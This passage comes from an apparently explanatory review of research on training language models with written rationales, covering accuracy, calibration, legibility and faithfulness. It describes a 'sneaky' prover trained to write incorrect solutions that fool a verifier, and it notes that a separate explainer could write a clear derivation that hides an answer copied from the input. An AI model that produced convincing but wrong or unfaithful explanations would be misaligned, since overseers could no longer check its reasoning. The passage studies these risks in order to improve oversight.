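The MultiArith result is much too large to be due to chance. Training on answers alone even left Llama 2 well below the 35.0% it scored with worked examples in its prompt. Rationales help with arithmetic because they let the model write down intermediate results. If a shop has three boxes of eight pens and sells five pens, a model that must answer immediately has to work out 3 × 8 − 5 before it writes its first token, while a model that writes a rationale can write 24 and then subtract 5. A question about where people keep grapes before checkout has no intermediate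 result to write down, so a rationale helps less.

STaR beat training on answers alone on five of Feng and colleagues' eight datasets and lost on the other three, while Self-motivated Learning beat answer-only training on all eight. One of STaR's three losses was on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where better rationales didn't help either. A model trained on rationales from the much larger GPT-3 scored 59.0% there, compared with 65.2% after training on answers alone.

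### Eighteen datasets, with and without rationales

Two studies from 2025 made the same comparison across many more tasks. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 18 datasets, with tasks ranging from mathematics and common sense to sorting news by topic. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept those that led to the correct answer, giving 20,000 training examples per dataset. They then fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B on rationales followed by answers and another on answers alone.

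Rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets. They raised it by more than 40 points on all four mathematics datasets, and also raised it on two sets of school science questions. Accuracy still fell on some tasks when the researchers trained other models or took the rationales from stronger ones. On a task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, trying other learning rates and training lengths reduced the drop in accuracy from 9.2 points to 4.7.

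To find out what caused the losses, Zhu and colleagues replaced the rationales for three language tasks with meaningless tokens of about the same length. Accuracy returned to the level of the model trained on answers, so the harm came from the rationales' content and not from their length or position. The researchers then examined 100 questions that only the model trained on answers got right. The rationale was illogical in 57 cases, missed the point in 18, and only repeated the question in 23. In one question, Jeffrey always stays up later than Hunter because one of them "wakes up late", and the model has to choose which. It wrote that Jeffrey stays up later because the other person wakes up late, and chose Hunter. When a model writes a mistake like this, the mistake becomes part of its input for the answer.

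The benefit of rationales was closely related to how hard the task was for the model trained on answers. According to the line Zhu and colleagues fitted, rationales help when that model scores below about 84% and hurt when it scores above that. (Their printed formula has a plus sign where the data require a minus.) Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because a model that already scores 95% can gain at most 5 points but can lose many more. The line is therefore a rough guide to when rationales are worth trying, and it doesn't show that difficulty by itself makes them useful.

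### Knowing when an answer is likely to be wrong

Zhu and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. They drew ten answers to each question, took the most common one as the final answer, and used its share of the ten as the model's confidence. They then grouped the answers by confidence and calculated

calibration error = average over all answers of |accuracy of the group − average confidence of the group|

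If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are correct, its calibration error for that group is 0.30. Fine-tuning usually makes models overconfident, because the training loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of answers it already gets right. Adding rationales to the training reduced the calibration error on 12 of the 18 datasets. On the five where they helped most, the average error was 0.506 after training on answers alone and 0.059 after training with rationales. This may be because the model learns to produce a whole passage instead of one letter or number, so training pushes it less towards certainty about the answer.

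Improvements in calibration and accuracy were strongly correlated across the datasets (0.97). Some correlation is expected, because if a model gave the same answer all ten times to every question, its calibration error would equal one minus its accuracy, and anything that made it more accurate would also make it better calibrated. But calibration improved on more datasets than accuracy did, so on at least a few tasks a user would get a slightly less accurate model with a better indication of when to doubt its answers.

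### When long rationales drown out short answers

Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, looked only at language tasks, such as detecting a writer's stance or classifying a text by topic. They collected 34 Chinese datasets, had a commercial model write about 250,000 rationales for the correct answers, and trained Qwen1.5 models of several sizes. The table shows average accuracy on five kinds of task:

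| Training | What the model writes first when tested | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Answer | 73.4% | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Rationale, then answer | Rationale | 61.3% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Answer, then rationale | Answer | 68.1% | 84.4% | 89.9% |
| Separate losses | Answer | 77.0% | 88.8% | 91.8% |
| Separate losses | Rationale | 65.5% | 81.8% | 88.1% |

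The two usual ways of adding rationales were worse than training on answers alone at every size. Even putting the rationale after the answer lowered accuracy, although a rationale in that position can't mislead the model while it answers. Shi and colleagues traced this to the way fine-tuning averages the loss over all tokens. If an answer has 2 tokens and its rationale has 98, the answer contributes only 2% of the average, so the model mostly learns to write rationales. Their remedy, which they call Align, presents the answer and the rationale as separate examples and adds up two averages:

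loss = average loss over answer tokens + average loss over rationale tokens

This method gives the rationale and the answer equal weight in training, however long the rationale is. It was the only method that consistently beat training on answers alone, though its advantage shrank from 3.6 points for the smallest model to 0.4 for the largest. On kinds of task missing from the training data, learning rationales added an average of 8 points for the smallest model and 1 point for the 7-billion-parameter model.

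The last two rows of the table come from the same trained models, which became more accurate after learning from rationales but were less accurate when they wrote a rationale before answering. When Shi and colleagues examined cases where only the direct answer was right, most of the errors were misreadings of the text rather than faulty logic. A written analysis tends to go through the whole passage, which gives the model more chances to misread it, while the direct answer often depends on one key phrase. The drop in accuracy from writing a rationale first shrank from 11.5 points for the smallest model to 3.7 for the largest, so it may well disappear in larger models.

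Answering first and explaining afterwards was the most accurate option for these tasks. People rated the explanations that the 7-billion-parameter model produced this way as comparable to those of the commercial model that had written the training data. But an explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it, so the gain in accuracy comes with a loss of causal faithfulness.

In both of these studies, the models learned rationales by imitation. Reinforcement learning on correct answers can have very different effects, as the CommonsenseQA results suggest and R1-Zero's progress on competition mathematics showed. Its drawback is that rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure that people can follow the reasoning.

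### The price of solutions that people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem several times in different ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They judged the original model's solutions reliably, but were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training.

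Kirchner and colleagues then trained for legibility, meaning that a reader can follow a solution well enough to spot any errors. They used a game between a "prover", which writes solutions, and a much smaller "verifier", which scores how convincing they are. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from all earlier rounds.
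2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning to play two roles. In its "helpful" role, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In its "sneaky" role, it should write incorrect ones that do so.

The sneaky solutions expose the verifier's weak points, so it becomes harder to fool and the helpful prover has to write solutions that are easier to check. By the end, contractors judged the helpful solutions as accurately as they had judged the original model's, and the prover was considerably more accurate than that model. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 60% for the prover and 80% for the model trained only for correct answers.

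Part of the tax may come from the reward they chose. If s is a solution's score from the verifier minus the average score for that problem, the helpful prover receives

s for a correct solution with an above-average score
−s for an incorrect solution with an above-average score
−1 for any solution with a below-average score

A correct but slightly unconvincing solution therefore gets −1, while an incorrect one that scores 0.2 above average gets only −0.2. The researchers prioritized convincingness because training went worse when they put correctness first. They also used one network for both the helpful and sneaky provers, and suspect that learning to be sneaky made the helpful prover less accurate towards the end of each round.

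The game's success depends on the gap in ability between the prover and the verifier. It worked when the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier ten times smaller than that, training became unstable, and with one as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to check. Rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score did not significantly improve the contractors' judgements, though that test was flawed in its design.

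### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their estimate of the tax was too high because one text had to serve both as the model's working and as a proof for the reader. They suggested using one model to find the answer and another to turn its working into a clear solution. Kim and Lee tested this with Llama 2 7B. They first trained a solver for correct answers and left it unchanged. They then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions so that they convinced a small verifier, with a penalty for changing the answer. On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the results were:

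| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss in accuracy almost disappeared. Separating the two roles may not be the only reason. The single model had to write its proof without working out the problem first, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. They also didn't test whether people could check the translated solutions more easily, and observed only that the solutions became shorter and more structured.

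### Is the reasoning of current models harder to read?

Models trained on outcomes seem to write reasoning that people find hard to follow. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) compared several kinds of reasoning text and found that people rated DeepSeek-R1's as the least interpretable and reported more mental effort and frustration when reading it. They rated correct reasoning steps generated by a program highest, with summaries and explanations of R1's reasoning in between.

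The same texts ranked differently as training data. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning other models on R1's reasoning led to higher accuracy than fine-tuning on the summaries or explanations, and that the program's clear steps helped least. The two papers report such similar human ratings that they are best treated as one piece of evidence. They suggest that models learn most from text people would not choose to read, so selecting training rationales for clarity could lower accuracy.

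How useful an explanation is also depends on who reads it. Roytburg and colleagues, who found that more accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to weaker models, also measured how long and repetitive the reasoning was. Gemma 3 12B wrote the shortest reasoning of the 12 models, averaging 686 tokens, but ranked seventh for usefulness. OpenReasoning-32B wrote more than eight times as much and ranked second. No model ranked in the top three on all five of the study's measures. A person with little time may prefer Gemma's reasoning, while a weaker model that needs every step does better with OpenReasoning's.

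Length doesn't explain the correlation with accuracy, which only changed from −0.39 to −0.37 when the researchers controlled for length. But the 12 models differ in size, training data and much else, so the comparison can't show that rewarding correct answers made their reasoning less useful. Kirchner and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of causation because they followed one model through training, though only on easy mathematics.

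Roytburg and colleagues could not include the leading commercial models because the models' developers provide only summaries of the reasoning. Users of those models already read a separate text written for them, much as in Kim and Lee's design.

### What faithfulness training costs

Clear reasoning can still be unfaithful, and few studies of faithfulness training have measured its effect on accuracy. The table brings together results for methods described earlier. Each row uses its own measure of faithfulness, so only the last column is comparable:

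| Training | Change in faithfulness measure | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sivakumaran and colleagues, reward from listeners only | Mentions of influential hints up 4.1 points | Down 3.2 points |
| The same reward, with separate training on answers | Mentions up 2.5 points | Up 1.8 points |
| Doi and colleagues, naming influential words in tweets | Faithful explanations up 11.5 points | Up 7.6 points |
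| Doi and colleagues, naming influential words in news | Faithful explanations up 9.6 points | Down 21.8 points |
| Hase and Potts, training with a simulator | G-mean up 31 to 48 points | Down about 1 to 2 points |
| Cheah, reward for mentioning influential insertions | Correlation up 0.19 to 0.62 on familiar datasets | Not measured |

Apart from the news result, the changes in accuracy are modest and go in both directions. The missing figure for Cheah's method matters because a model could become less accurate without any effect on its reward. A penalty for changed answers, like the one Guo and colleagues used, would limit this but wouldn't measure whether the answers are right.

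### A real conflict or a missing term?

Training a model to explain its answers can lower its accuracy for two reasons. The model may be unable to explain better without answering worse, or the training may include no signal for correct answers, so nothing keeps the answers from drifting. Researchers can tell which reason applies by adding such a signal and checking whether accuracy still falls.

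Several of the accuracy losses shrink or disappear when training also targets correct answers. Feng and colleagues recovered eight points on CommonsenseQA by rewarding correct answers, and Shi and colleagues turned a loss into a small gain by training on the answer as a separate part of the objective. MARIO, which also scores correctness, raised accuracy on all five of its datasets. Hase and Potts did not reward correct answers, which may also explain their small drop in accuracy.

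Rewarding correct answers doesn't always prevent a loss of accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded them, and their model still lost accuracy. Sivakumaran and colleagues found that adding correctness to the listeners' reward didn't remove the loss, but training on answers separately did. Kim and Lee removed it by using a separate translator. In these cases, explaining well and answering correctly conflicted only when they had to share a reward or a text.

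Some conflicts would remain under any design. In Ferreira and colleagues' test with the forbidden solution, a model would lose accuracy if it obeyed the instruction not to use the solution, but not if it used the solution and admitted doing so. The loss therefore comes from following the instruction, not from explaining honestly.

A drawback of separating the explanation from the working is that the explanation may not show what led to the answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's answer, which is a much weaker condition than reporting how the solver reached it. Their translator is rewarded for convincing the verifier, which judges only whether a solution is correct. If the solver had copied its answer from a solution left in the input, the translator could write a clear, correct derivation that didn't mention the copying.
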